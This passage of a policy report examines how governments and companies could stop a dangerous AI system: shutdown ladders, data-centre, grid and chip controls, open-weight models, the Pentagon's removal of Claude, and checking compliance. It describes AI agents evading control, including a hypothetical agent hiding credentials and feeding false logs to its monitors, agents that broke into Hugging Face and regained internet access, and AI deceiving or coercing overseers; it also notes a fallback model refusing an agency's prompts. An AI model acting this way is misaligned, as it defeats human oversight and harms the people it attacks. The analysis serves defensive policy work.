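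| Open-weight model | Each person or company running a copy, and their hosts | Close its own service and download page |
| System abroad | The local operator and host, under local law | Stop it only if the developer runs it |

If the letter vendor fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the developer keeps the weights and can stop the modified version as easily as the original. If the vendor fine-tunes its own copy, only the vendor and its host can stop that version.

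Someone who steals a model is unlikely to obey an order to stop running it. A company that rents computers to the thief probably would, but it may not know what its customer is running.

### Matching an incident to a way of stopping it

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in November 2026, sort the ways of stopping an AI system into levels, from chips and buildings to communications networks and the software that lets a system act. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control over a means of stopping the system. An intervention owner need not be the model's developer or the owner of the technology.

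The owner of a network or data centre can act narrowly or broadly. A network owner can temporarily block one numeric address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Developers and operators have similar choices. The developer behind the letter program can cancel one vendor's credential or close the endpoint, and an agent's operator can remove one tool or stop the agent's software. Broader actions tend to disrupt more people unconnected to the incident.

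Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials ask four questions before issuing an order:

- Where does the incident come from?
- Which action, or combination of actions, would stop it with the least disruption?
- Who owns that means of stopping it, and how can officials reach them?
- How will anyone check that it worked?

Suppose a hospital traces an attack by an AI agent to a cloud provider's IP address. The least disruptive action is probably for the provider to suspend the one customer using that address, which it can do if someone answers its emergency line. The hospital can then check whether the attack stops and whether it resumes from another address.

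In July, Hugging Face could intervene on its own servers but didn't know where the attack came from, so it could protect only itself. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad actions at once, with more coordination among the parties responsible for them.

### Six rungs, from monitoring to the power grid

The October 2026 Brown University white paper by Colgan and colleagues arranges the possible responses as a ladder. It covers loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. It leaves out deliberate misuse and ordinary breakdowns because officials can order an owner to act in those cases.

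| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the network or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on other companies' machines |
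| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Compel network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | One missed connection is enough to keep the system online, and legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

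Developers are trying to speed up the early steps of a response. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures could cut days from a response on OpenAI's own systems, but they would presumably have no effect on a copy on a customer's servers.

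Colgan and colleagues describe four ways the upper rungs could fail and leave the grid as the last option. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to, the AI may have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or the people responsible may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A developer could realistically be unwilling even without a hostile AI, because a shutdown costs money and helps competitors. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch".

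These failures may also share a cause. If each had an independent 10% chance, all four would coincide once in 10,000 incidents (0.1⁴). But a capable AI might cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. If it managed this in 1% of incidents, the four failures would coincide about 100 times as often. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why adding more safeguards of the same kind may help less than expected.

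#### A licensed agent that its developer can't reach

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a hypothetical case. A developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which fine-tunes it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the modified agent or its hardware.

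Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of its access. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. Defenders can't keep up, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual because the agent feeds it false logs.

Several parts of this story resemble real events. Anthropic's Pentagon deployment shows that a developer can lack control over a licensed model, and agents have used credentials that their operators didn't know about. The long period without detection is more speculative. With hundreds of victims, investigators would have many chances to trace the payments or network traffic back to the firm. Once they convinced its managers, the firm could switch off its own servers.

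The danger therefore lasts as long as it takes to identify the firm and persuade it to act, or to get a court order if it refuses. A shutdown mandate could shorten this period by requiring every private licence to name one person at the customer and one at the data centre who can each stop the system at any hour. It could also require the customer to log network traffic on equipment the agent can't alter.

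### Why cutting the power might not stop the computing

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut a data centre's power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They conclude that US officials couldn't lawfully cut the power quickly enough, and that the realistic way to compel an unwilling company is through the courts.

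#### Location

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a model can run at smaller sites, which are more numerous and harder to detect. A large model may also run across many machines. Even when investigators find the right building, they may need to know which customer's machines to disconnect.

A slow response gives the system time to move. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up about 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could copy it in just over 13 minutes. The copy would still need powerful chips to run, which limits where it could go.

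An agent's software is much smaller than the model it uses and can move in seconds if it can reach a suitable model elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their analysis applies to a less mobile system on hardware that officials can identify.

#### Legal authority

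Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules weren't written for cases where an industrial site must be disconnected urgently, or where activity inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order disconnection, but a rogue agent could copy itself in the meantime.

The best-known federal emergency power over electricity, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is meant to keep electricity flowing rather than cut it off. *The President and the Power Grid* explains that it lets the Energy Department order the "temporary" connection of power plants or transmission lines during a war or other emergency.

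Federal officials have nevertheless moved quickly when the grid was under strain. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use backup generators so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Both measures switch data centres from the grid to backup power, which keeps their computers running.

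#### Backup power

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost grid connection. In Virginia, which has a large concentration of data centres, a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 left data centres on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

In another incident, data centres in Fairfax County all switched to generators at once, and the grid operator and local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts (Quartz, 2026). Abruptly disconnecting a cluster of data centres could therefore endanger the grid without stopping the model.

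Cutting a site's grid connection doesn't stop the computing until somebody turns off the generators or their fuel runs out. Turning them off normally requires the operator's help or entry to the site. An operator willing to help could switch off the relevant servers instead, so cutting the grid connection would add little. If the operator refuses, the cut takes days to work. Colgan and colleagues also regard cutting the connection as a weak backstop.

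In a national catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues consider a less extreme emergency, in which people would still expect the government to follow the law.

### What clouds, data centres and carriers can do

A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account, stop its rented machines and block their connections without the developer's help. It usually has the customer's name and payment details, but it can't necessarily tell which model a rented machine is running. If an order names only the model, the provider may have to inspect customers' files or rely on indirect evidence, such as patterns of power use and network traffic.

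*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends strong identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and job platforms. These checks are meant to stop a rogue AI from renting computers, opening accounts or hiring people. They wouldn't have stopped the agent in the Brown scenario, because it used a verified customer's billing account. Providers would also have to notice when a known customer suddenly behaved differently.

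The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't cover a provider that only rented computers to somebody running a stolen or open-weight copy of a model, since the provider wouldn't be offering the model itself. An order against the developer then wouldn't apply to the provider, which is the company best placed to act.

In a shared data centre, customers may own their servers and rent only space, power and connections. The operator can cut power to one customer's equipment without affecting anyone else's, provided it has an accurate record of who owns what. It can also cut backup power to that equipment, which a utility can't do from outside.

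Network carriers can disconnect a facility without turning off its machines. This preserves data in the machines' memory that a power cut would erase, which helps investigators. Disconnection prevents the model from receiving outside requests or attacking outside systems, but programs inside the facility can keep using it. If five carriers each connect a building and only four comply, the building stays online.

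Blocking one network address is easier than blocking a whole facility, but a customer can often get another address in minutes. Blocking the facility is harder to evade but disconnects every other customer in the building. An official should therefore ask the data centre operator to isolate particular machines before asking carriers to disconnect the site.

### Locating and controlling the chips

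*Technical Requirements* rates each measure by how ready the technology was in 2025. "High" means no technical hurdle remains, "medium" means the measure would take significant work to put into practice, and "low" means no working prototype exists. The ratings don't reflect whether any government has the legal power or political support to use a measure.

| Measure | Readiness | What it would contribute to a shutdown |
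|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | A list of sites that received AI chips |
| Inspecting data centres | High | A check that the chips are still there |
| Controls at the data centre, such as switches for chips | High | A way to stop selected machines |
| Moving AI chips into registered data centres | Medium | Fewer places to search |
| Chips that report their location | Low | Faster warning when somebody moves them |
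| Limits built into chips | Low | Enforcement without relying on the operator |
| Controls on personal computers | Low | Some reach over small copies |

Shipment records are useful only if resellers report where the chips go next, and they do not show which model a chip is running. Even with a complete list of chips, an inspector would need the operator's records or fingerprinting tests to find the model covered by the order.

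One proposed way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds for the round trip, the chip can be no more than

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* kilometres away.

A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 kilometres of the server. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but only somebody who has copied its key can make it seem closer. Several servers could narrow the area, but probably not to one building. This method is better for detecting smuggled chips than for finding a model during an emergency.

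Other proposals would let authorities stop chips directly. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a "keep-alive" message every minute and stop if none arrived. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes an older idea for a second processor that holds a digital licence that a regulator could renew or revoke. The chip could also disable itself if someone tampered with it.

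If chips needed a keep-alive message every minute, an order could take effect within a minute, but a one-minute failure of the message service could stop every chip that depends on it. Letting chips run for 24 hours without a message would protect them from most outages, but would also let a dangerous model run for another day. The short-lived tokens that agents use involve the same tradeoff, because quicker revocation means greater dependence on a central service.

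A remote switch would be a valuable target for hackers, as HotHardware notes, and a repressive government could use it against projects it dislikes. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, Castro (2024) argues that such controls would raise chipmakers' costs and make customers fear that the US government could shut down their computing unilaterally. That fear would be reasonable after the June directive. Foreign buyers might choose chips without the switch, and it would then reach fewer machines.

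For the next few years, measures carried out by data centre operators look more useful than controls built into new chips. They work with existing hardware, and an operator can limit them to the affected machines. Chip controls would matter more if operators were unwilling to comply, but those operators would also have the strongest reason to keep using older chips that lack them.

### Sending a stop signal to the agent

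Website owners can also put text on a page telling a visiting agent to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park) tests this with a benchmark called KILLBENCH, which contains 550 malicious prompts across eight kinds of harmful task. The researchers placed one of four stop messages on the second page each agent visited. They also tested the messages on agents doing 250 harmless tasks.

Whether an agent stopped depended heavily on the underlying model and partly on chance. All of the messages stopped harmless agents too. They would probably work less well on ordinary websites than in the test, which ensured that agents saw them. A site owner under attack might accept blocking every agent, but a regulator couldn't rely on this method to stop only one model.

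### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can later remove its download page and close its own endpoint, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. A hosting site can stop new downloads from its own servers, and large cloud providers can stop offering the model or refuse to run it. These measures don't remove existing copies, but they make the model harder and more expensive to use.

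How hard it is to stop such a model depends on its size. A model with nine billion weights needs about 9 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, which fits on a good gaming graphics card, so its users don't need a cloud provider. A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus the memory used while running it.

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, those 13 chips cost $26 an hour. If removal from the large clouds doubled the price, running the model around the clock would cost about $1,250 a day instead of $620. The increase would discourage many hobbyists and small businesses, but it would hardly matter to a criminal group that expected to steal millions.

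Removal also has to cover modified copies, which a hosting site would miss if it blocked only the original file's hash. People already share models with their safeguards removed, and KILLBENCH used the most popular "uncensored" version of a Qwen model on Hugging Face in one of its tests. A hosting site could search for models that list the original as their ancestor, but an uploader trying to evade the block would not list it.

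#### Should hosts have a legal duty to act?

The best argument for regulating hosts is that they are among the few identifiable companies left once a developer has published its weights. They can act within hours, and many legitimate users would follow their decision. Removing the weights would also stop products that download them whenever they start a new server. If the danger came from a flaw that attackers could exploit in every copy, a notice on the download page could warn people who might never hear of a government order.

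Requiring hosts to remove a dangerous model could also slow its spread if the danger becomes clear soon after release. Suppose 1,000 people a day download the model. If hosts removed it after two days, about 2,000 people would have downloaded it directly from them, compared with 30,000 after a month. Some of the 2,000 would share their copies, but fewer people would have one to share.

Opponents can reply that determined users are the least likely to be affected. If 10,000 people hold copies and 99% delete them on request, 100 copies remain, and any remaining holder can upload one elsewhere. Criminals would keep their access, while researchers, small companies and hospitals that use the model responsibly would lose convenient access. Users might also move to hosts that keep fewer records, which would make a dependency map less complete.

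Hosts could also remove too many models. A site facing heavy fines might delete every model that resembled the one in the order, and today's fingerprinting tests would wrongly match some of them. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) questions whether even a government power to require companies to shut down their own AI services is as simple a solution as it appears. A list of banned files would be an even less complete solution.

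A narrow duty on large hosts still seems worthwhile for a model that creates a severe danger. An order could require them to remove identified files, keep a copy for investigators, stop running the model for customers and notify recent downloaders whose contact details they have. It should give hosts a way to challenge the removal of files wrongly identified as the model. Officials should describe the result as reduced availability, and call it a shutdown only on systems they have checked.

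The House bill would rarely apply to a site that offers free downloads, because the site would have to earn $500 million from the particular system. Lowering that threshold for everyone would burden many small software companies. A separate duty for the largest hosting sites would be more precise.

Governments have much more control over an open model before its release. *Technical Requirements* considers limits on releasing dangerous open models essential to most of the plans it examines for halting AI, and rates them as technically ready. Such limits also block beneficial uses, on the basis of tests that may overstate or miss the danger. Unlike publication, though, a mistaken delay can be reversed.

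### Copies in other countries

A government can reach a copy of a model running abroad through companies that operate in its own country. The United States could order an American cloud provider to stop a customer's machines in a foreign data centre, although local law might forbid the provider to comply. If a foreign company runs the model on its own chips, American officials can ask the company's government for help or block the endpoint for users in the United States. Blocking protects some domestic users, but it doesn't stop people abroad from using the model or prevent the model from attacking American systems through other addresses.

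Britain would face the same limits with a power over its own data centres, which couldn't stop a model from running in Virginia.

*Technical Requirements* calls for international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon, because tracking will become harder as chips spread. Governments could use a register to identify which foreign data centres to ask about. Another government could still refuse to shut one down, especially if it valued the model or distrusted the requesting country. Governments would need to agree on contacts and acceptable evidence in advance, since negotiating these during an incident could take longer than copying the model's weights.

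If a dangerous AI had spread to personal computers in many countries, finding every copy might be impossible. *Technical Requirements* lists electromagnetic weapons, widespread cyberattacks and shutting down parts of the electrical grid as subjects for research, and says it is unclear whether stopping such a system is technically feasible. Vermeer has explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system. Hall calls these agents far more speculative than existing security tools. No shutdown mandate now in force or before Congress provides for measures on this scale.

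## How can a model be shut off without causing greater harm to those who depend on it?

Most users can wait when a model is shut off. But if a hospital uses the model to decide which scans a doctor reads first, a sudden stop could delay an urgent diagnosis. An official has to weigh that harm against the harm of leaving the model on. Preparation can make the stop much less damaging.

### How a cut-off spreads

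The simplest effect of a shutdown is that programs that use the model fail directly. The insurer's letter program sends a request, gets an error and produces no letter. The staff notice at once and can start writing letters by hand.

Other systems may then fail, and they can take longer to recover than the one that failed first. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at AWS interfered with each other and left a database service without a working internet address. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but by then services that relied on the database had developed their own backlogs and faults, which took Amazon almost 12 more hours to clear.

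| Outage | Duration | Cause | Some services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 June 2025 | More than 10 hours | A routine system update disconnected many AI servers from the network | ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface |
| AWS, 20 October 2025 | About 14.5 hours | A blank address record for a database service | Snapchat, Signal, Perplexity, Lloyds Bank |
| Microsoft Azure, 29 October 2025 | More than 8 hours | A faulty configuration change in a service that routes web traffic | Microsoft 365, Xbox, Alaska Airlines |
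| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About 3 hours at its worst, almost 6 in all | An oversized file crashed software that handles web traffic | ChatGPT, Claude, X |

When a model is withdrawn, a fallback such as an older model, another supplier or a manual procedure can take over, but the Cloudflare outage showed that a fallback can become unavailable at the same time as the model it is meant to replace. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had not failed, but both companies' websites relied on Cloudflare. A business that planned to use Claude whenever ChatGPT was down could have lost access to both.

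These outages are an imperfect guide to a mandated shutdown. Engineers worked to end them and succeeded within a day, whereas Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days. On the other hand, an order against one model leaves most other models running, so more customers can switch to another model.

However, the substitute may not have enough capacity for the withdrawn model's customers. Suppose another developer's model can handle 1,100 requests a second and already receives 700. If those customers bring another 600, the total of 1,300 exceeds its capacity. Requests then queue, and even people who never used the withdrawn model get slow answers or none.

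A third effect is harder to notice. Suppose the vendor's complaint sorter switches to a fallback model that answers every request but marks only 30 of every 1,000 complaints as urgent, where the old model marked 80. The insurer sees no error message, but 50 of every 1,000 complaints that would have gone to the front of the queue now wait with the rest.

A fallback may also refuse work that the old model accepted. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude instead of the version for government, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, but an agency that switched models during an emergency might have to wait for such a fix.

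### What a safe stop means in finance, health care and industry

#### Finance

A trading agent that is shut off between two linked trades can leave its firm worse off than if it had made neither. For example, it might buy $10 million of bonds and be shut off before it makes a second trade to protect the firm against a fall in their price. A safe shutdown would block new trades, complete or reverse the unfinished pair, and pass the remaining positions to a human trader.

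EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Cancelling these orders doesn't undo completed trades, so somebody still has to manage those.

DORA, the EU law behind the financial sector's supplier register, also requires firms to have tested exit plans for technology that supports critical functions. Their contracts must provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running. A shutdown order might make that unlawful, in which case an exit plan that relies on the transition period would fail when the firm needed it.

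British rules are closer to what a shutdown requires, because the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects firms to plan for a "stressed exit", such as one forced by the sudden failure of an important supplier. Firms must also set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption that each important service can tolerate. Officials could use those limits to decide which firms need help first.

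#### Health care

Shutting off a model safely in a hospital depends on staff who can take over its work. US health privacy rules require hospitals to have an emergency plan, but the plan is meant to protect patients' records, not to keep care going. If ending the supply of a medical device could cause serious harm, EU law requires its manufacturer to give hospitals and authorities six months' notice, unless circumstances are exceptional. The developer of a general-purpose model inside the device has no equivalent duty.

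Staff may also lose practice while the AI is doing part of their job. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Still, a hospital that plans for staff to take over from the AI should have them work without it regularly.

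#### Industrial control

It is sometimes safer to stop a machine with the power still on. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes a stop that removes power immediately from one that keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest. A robot arm holding a heavy part may need the second kind, because it could drop the part if it lost power mid-movement.

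An AI model that only recommends settings is easier to shut off than one that sends commands directly. If a conventional controller keeps a chemical reactor within fixed limits, the plant can continue at the last safe setting without the model's advice. If the model sends commands directly, the controller needs a rule for what to do when they stop. Keeping the last setting could be wrong if the last command was to open a valve for ten seconds, because the valve might stay open.

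### Removing Claude from the US government

The June cut-off took hours, but a second withdrawal of Anthropic's models in 2026 took months and better shows how hard it is to remove a model that an organisation has built into its work.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave some, such as the Pentagon, six months. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal status for suppliers whose products an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

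#### Cutting first and mapping later

Several civilian agencies blocked Claude before they knew what depended on it. The Office of Personnel Management cut off access the same day, and the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its version and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The court's order doesn't mention any public service failing as a result, but the case was about harm to Anthropic, so neither side had much reason to look for such failures.

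The Pentagon could not move so quickly because Claude was part of Maven, an intelligence analysis platform run by the software company Palantir. The military reportedly kept using the model in operations after the president's order (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted to avoid a sudden stop, saying troops should not lose important tools during major combat (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

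#### Deadlines and exemptions

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military units and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that she allowed exemptions only for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative. Each applicant needed a plan for reducing the risk. CBS News reports that only Davies could grant an exemption and that the memo covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

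Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

The order was also slow to reach the people who had to carry it out. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May. On 9 July, 132 days after Hegseth's announcement, the Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors, some of whom had heard earlier. The contractors had until 1 August to find and report every use of Anthropic's products, and until 1 September to remove the products.

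Contractors reported their own uses of Claude through an online form. Breaking Defense notes that this was difficult because software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application relies on Claude. An honest contractor could therefore file an incomplete report, and no one could detect the omission from the form alone.

Other companies acted much faster than the order required. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by one investor stopped using Claude for defence work within days and began replacing it. Trade associations told the court that the measures had thrown workflows "into disarray". A long phase-out can't prevent such disruption if companies fear losing their contracts for using the product at all.

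#### Progress

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models by 10 September and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and had an interest in reporting success. He didn't explain what the 90% measured, and the remaining 10% could include the systems that were hardest to change.

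BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 October, 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. Testing may also have contributed. The court notes that the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model before operational use, and a replacement from another company presumably needed similar checks.

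Michael said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". It has since added models from several companies. If it had done so earlier, the withdrawal would probably have been much quicker.

#### The lawsuits

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process.

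On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently under the second law, voting two to one to uphold the designation and let the removal continue (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has overturned similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018. If Anthropic wins, contractors may have spent months removing a product they were entitled to keep.

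Civilian agencies could still get Claude. In September, while the Pentagon was removing it, Anthropic extended its $1-per-user deal with the government's central purchasing agency by one month, to 31 October, according to Will (2026) in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

### Designing a less harmful stop

Most ways of reducing the damage from a shutdown take time, but companies and regulators can do much of the work before an emergency. The times below are rough estimates, except in the Air Force example.

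| Measure | Delay if prepared in advance | Delay if improvised |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of uses | None | Days or weeks (the Air Force laboratory allowed 23 days just to find them) |
| Advance notice | The whole notice period | The notice period, plus time to find contacts |
| Withdrawal in four hourly steps | Three hours until the last step | Longer, because somebody has to divide the users into groups |
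| Clear error messages | Almost none | An hour or more to write and install them |
| Tested fallback | Minutes to switch | Days or weeks of testing |
| Exemptions | None, but some of the danger remains | Hours to check who qualifies |

Ranking the model's uses starts with how long each can be interrupted before somebody gets hurt or loses a lot of money. The insurer might rank urgent medical claims first, ordinary payments second and complaint letters last. Each of the vendor's clients has to draw up its own ranking.

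Advance notice is appropriate when the danger is growing slowly or the model is being withdrawn for legal reasons. It is a bad idea when people are misusing the model, since they would use the remaining hours to finish what they are doing. It may be even worse if the model itself is the danger and can read the notice.

Withdrawing a model in steps protects its substitute from a sudden surge in traffic. In the earlier example, 600 requests a second would move to a model with room for 400. If the developer moved 150 immediately and another 150 after each hour, the substitute would not run out of room until the third step, so its operator would have two hours to add servers. The drawback is that the dangerous model would run at 75%, 50% and 25% of its normal traffic for an hour each, which equals an hour and a half of full operation.

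Error messages should include, in machine-readable form, whether the stop is temporary and which fallbacks the shutdown order permits. Each customer should choose in advance whether its product switches to a fallback automatically or stops. An email-polishing tool can switch without much risk. A tool that suggests drug doses should stop and alert a pharmacist unless the hospital has already tested the fallback.

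That test can be small. If a fallback misses 5% of urgent complaints, trying it on 60 old complaints that staff have marked as urgent gives the vendor a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The vendor would have to repeat the test whenever either model changed. It should also occasionally run some real work on the fallback, because an accuracy test wouldn't show whether the supplier has enough capacity.

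Companies can cover some of this in contracts before any law does. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says some companies already ask their AI vendors for provisions like a kill switch. She advises them to decide how, when and at what level to use these controls, so that they don't disable technology they rely on. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) also warns that organisations need a plan for a shutdown that somebody else orders.

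The Pentagon's exemption rules require applicants to show that no alternative exists and to have a plan for reducing the risk, and both requirements are worth copying. But having one official approve every exemption would be too slow in an emergency. If 300 services applied and each decision took half an hour, the last one would wait 150 hours. A regulator could avoid this delay by approving critical services in advance. It could also give each exemption an expiry date, so that a claim of "no alternative" doesn't become permanent.

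### Comparing the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing

Suppose criminals are using a model to break into companies. Officials estimate a 2% chance each hour of an attack that costs $100 million, so the expected harm of leaving the model on is $2 million an hour. Shutting the model off completely would cost its legitimate users $1.5 million an hour. Hospitals and other critical services would bear $1.1 million of this, and other users $0.4 million. These figures are invented.

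Officials could also stop the model for everyone except the critical services. Criminals might take over one of the exempt accounts, so assume that 10% of the danger remains. If *H* is the expected hourly harm of leaving the model on, the three choices cost, in millions of dollars an hour:

- leave it on: *H* = 2.0
- full stop: 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5
- stop with exemptions: 0.1*H* + 0.4 = 0.6

The full stop is better than doing nothing, and the stop with exemptions is much better than either, but the best choice depends on the size of the danger. If the danger is below about $0.44 million an hour, officials should leave the model on. If it is above $11 million an hour, they should stop the model completely, because the tenth of the danger that remains with exemptions is worse than cutting off the hospitals. Between those values, exemptions cause the least harm.

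Exemptions therefore also reduce how much evidence officials need before they act. A full stop is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 1.5% an hour. With exemptions, a chance of about 0.44% an hour is enough. An official who can only order a full stop would have to wait for stronger evidence while the attacks continued.

These figures assume the list of exempt services already exists. If officials need two hours to draw it up, they must decide whether the model should run in the meantime.

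| Choice | Expected harm over 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Leave the model on | $48.0 million |
| Full stop throughout | $36.0 million |
| Leave it on for two hours, then stop it with exemptions | $17.2 million |
| Full stop for two hours, then readmit critical services | $16.2 million |
| Stop with exemptions from the start | $14.4 million |

Without a list of critical services, the better choice here is to stop everyone and then readmit those services. The choice would reverse if each of the first two hours of a full stop cost more than $2 million, for example because surgeons were using the model during operations.

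The 10% figure matters most when the danger comes from the model itself. If the model is giving hospitals harmful advice, exempting them might leave 70% of the danger in place. The stop with exemptions would then cost $1.8 million an hour (0.7 × 2.0 + 0.4), more than the full stop.

The harm from a shutdown changes over time. A hospital may manage well by hand for an afternoon but badly after a week, while a bank with a good fallback may take most of its losses in the first ten minutes. Officials should therefore keep comparing the harm of shutting the model off with the harm of leaving it on as reports come in. They should also list possible deaths separately, because a single total in dollars can hide a choice between many small losses and a few lives.

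The same comparison makes the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage harder to believe. If officials had thought Anthropic might disable a military system at any moment, six more months of use would have been very risky. They may have judged that losing Claude during a war was riskier still. But Judge Lin observed that the government had shown no harm from the more than five months in which her injunction blocked the California measures, which suggests that continued use posed little danger.

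## How can a regulator check that an order has been carried out?

A company can believe in good faith that it has stopped an AI system when it hasn't. On 5 July 2026, two weeks before OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, its security team began investigating an outage on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. An auditor who checked only whether the team had fixed the weaknesses it knew about would have been satisfied, but by 8 July the agents had used the same server to get back onto the internet.

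A company that reports a shutdown could be making any of three claims:

- the endpoints on its list no longer serve the model
- no endpoint missing from the list serves the model
- the developer no longer runs the model internally

How many of these a regulator has to check depends on the order. An order that only ends public access still lets the developer run the model internally, and the danger can come from that use. The main model behind the July intrusion was an internal research model with no customers, so tests of public endpoints would have found nothing.

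### Testing the known endpoints

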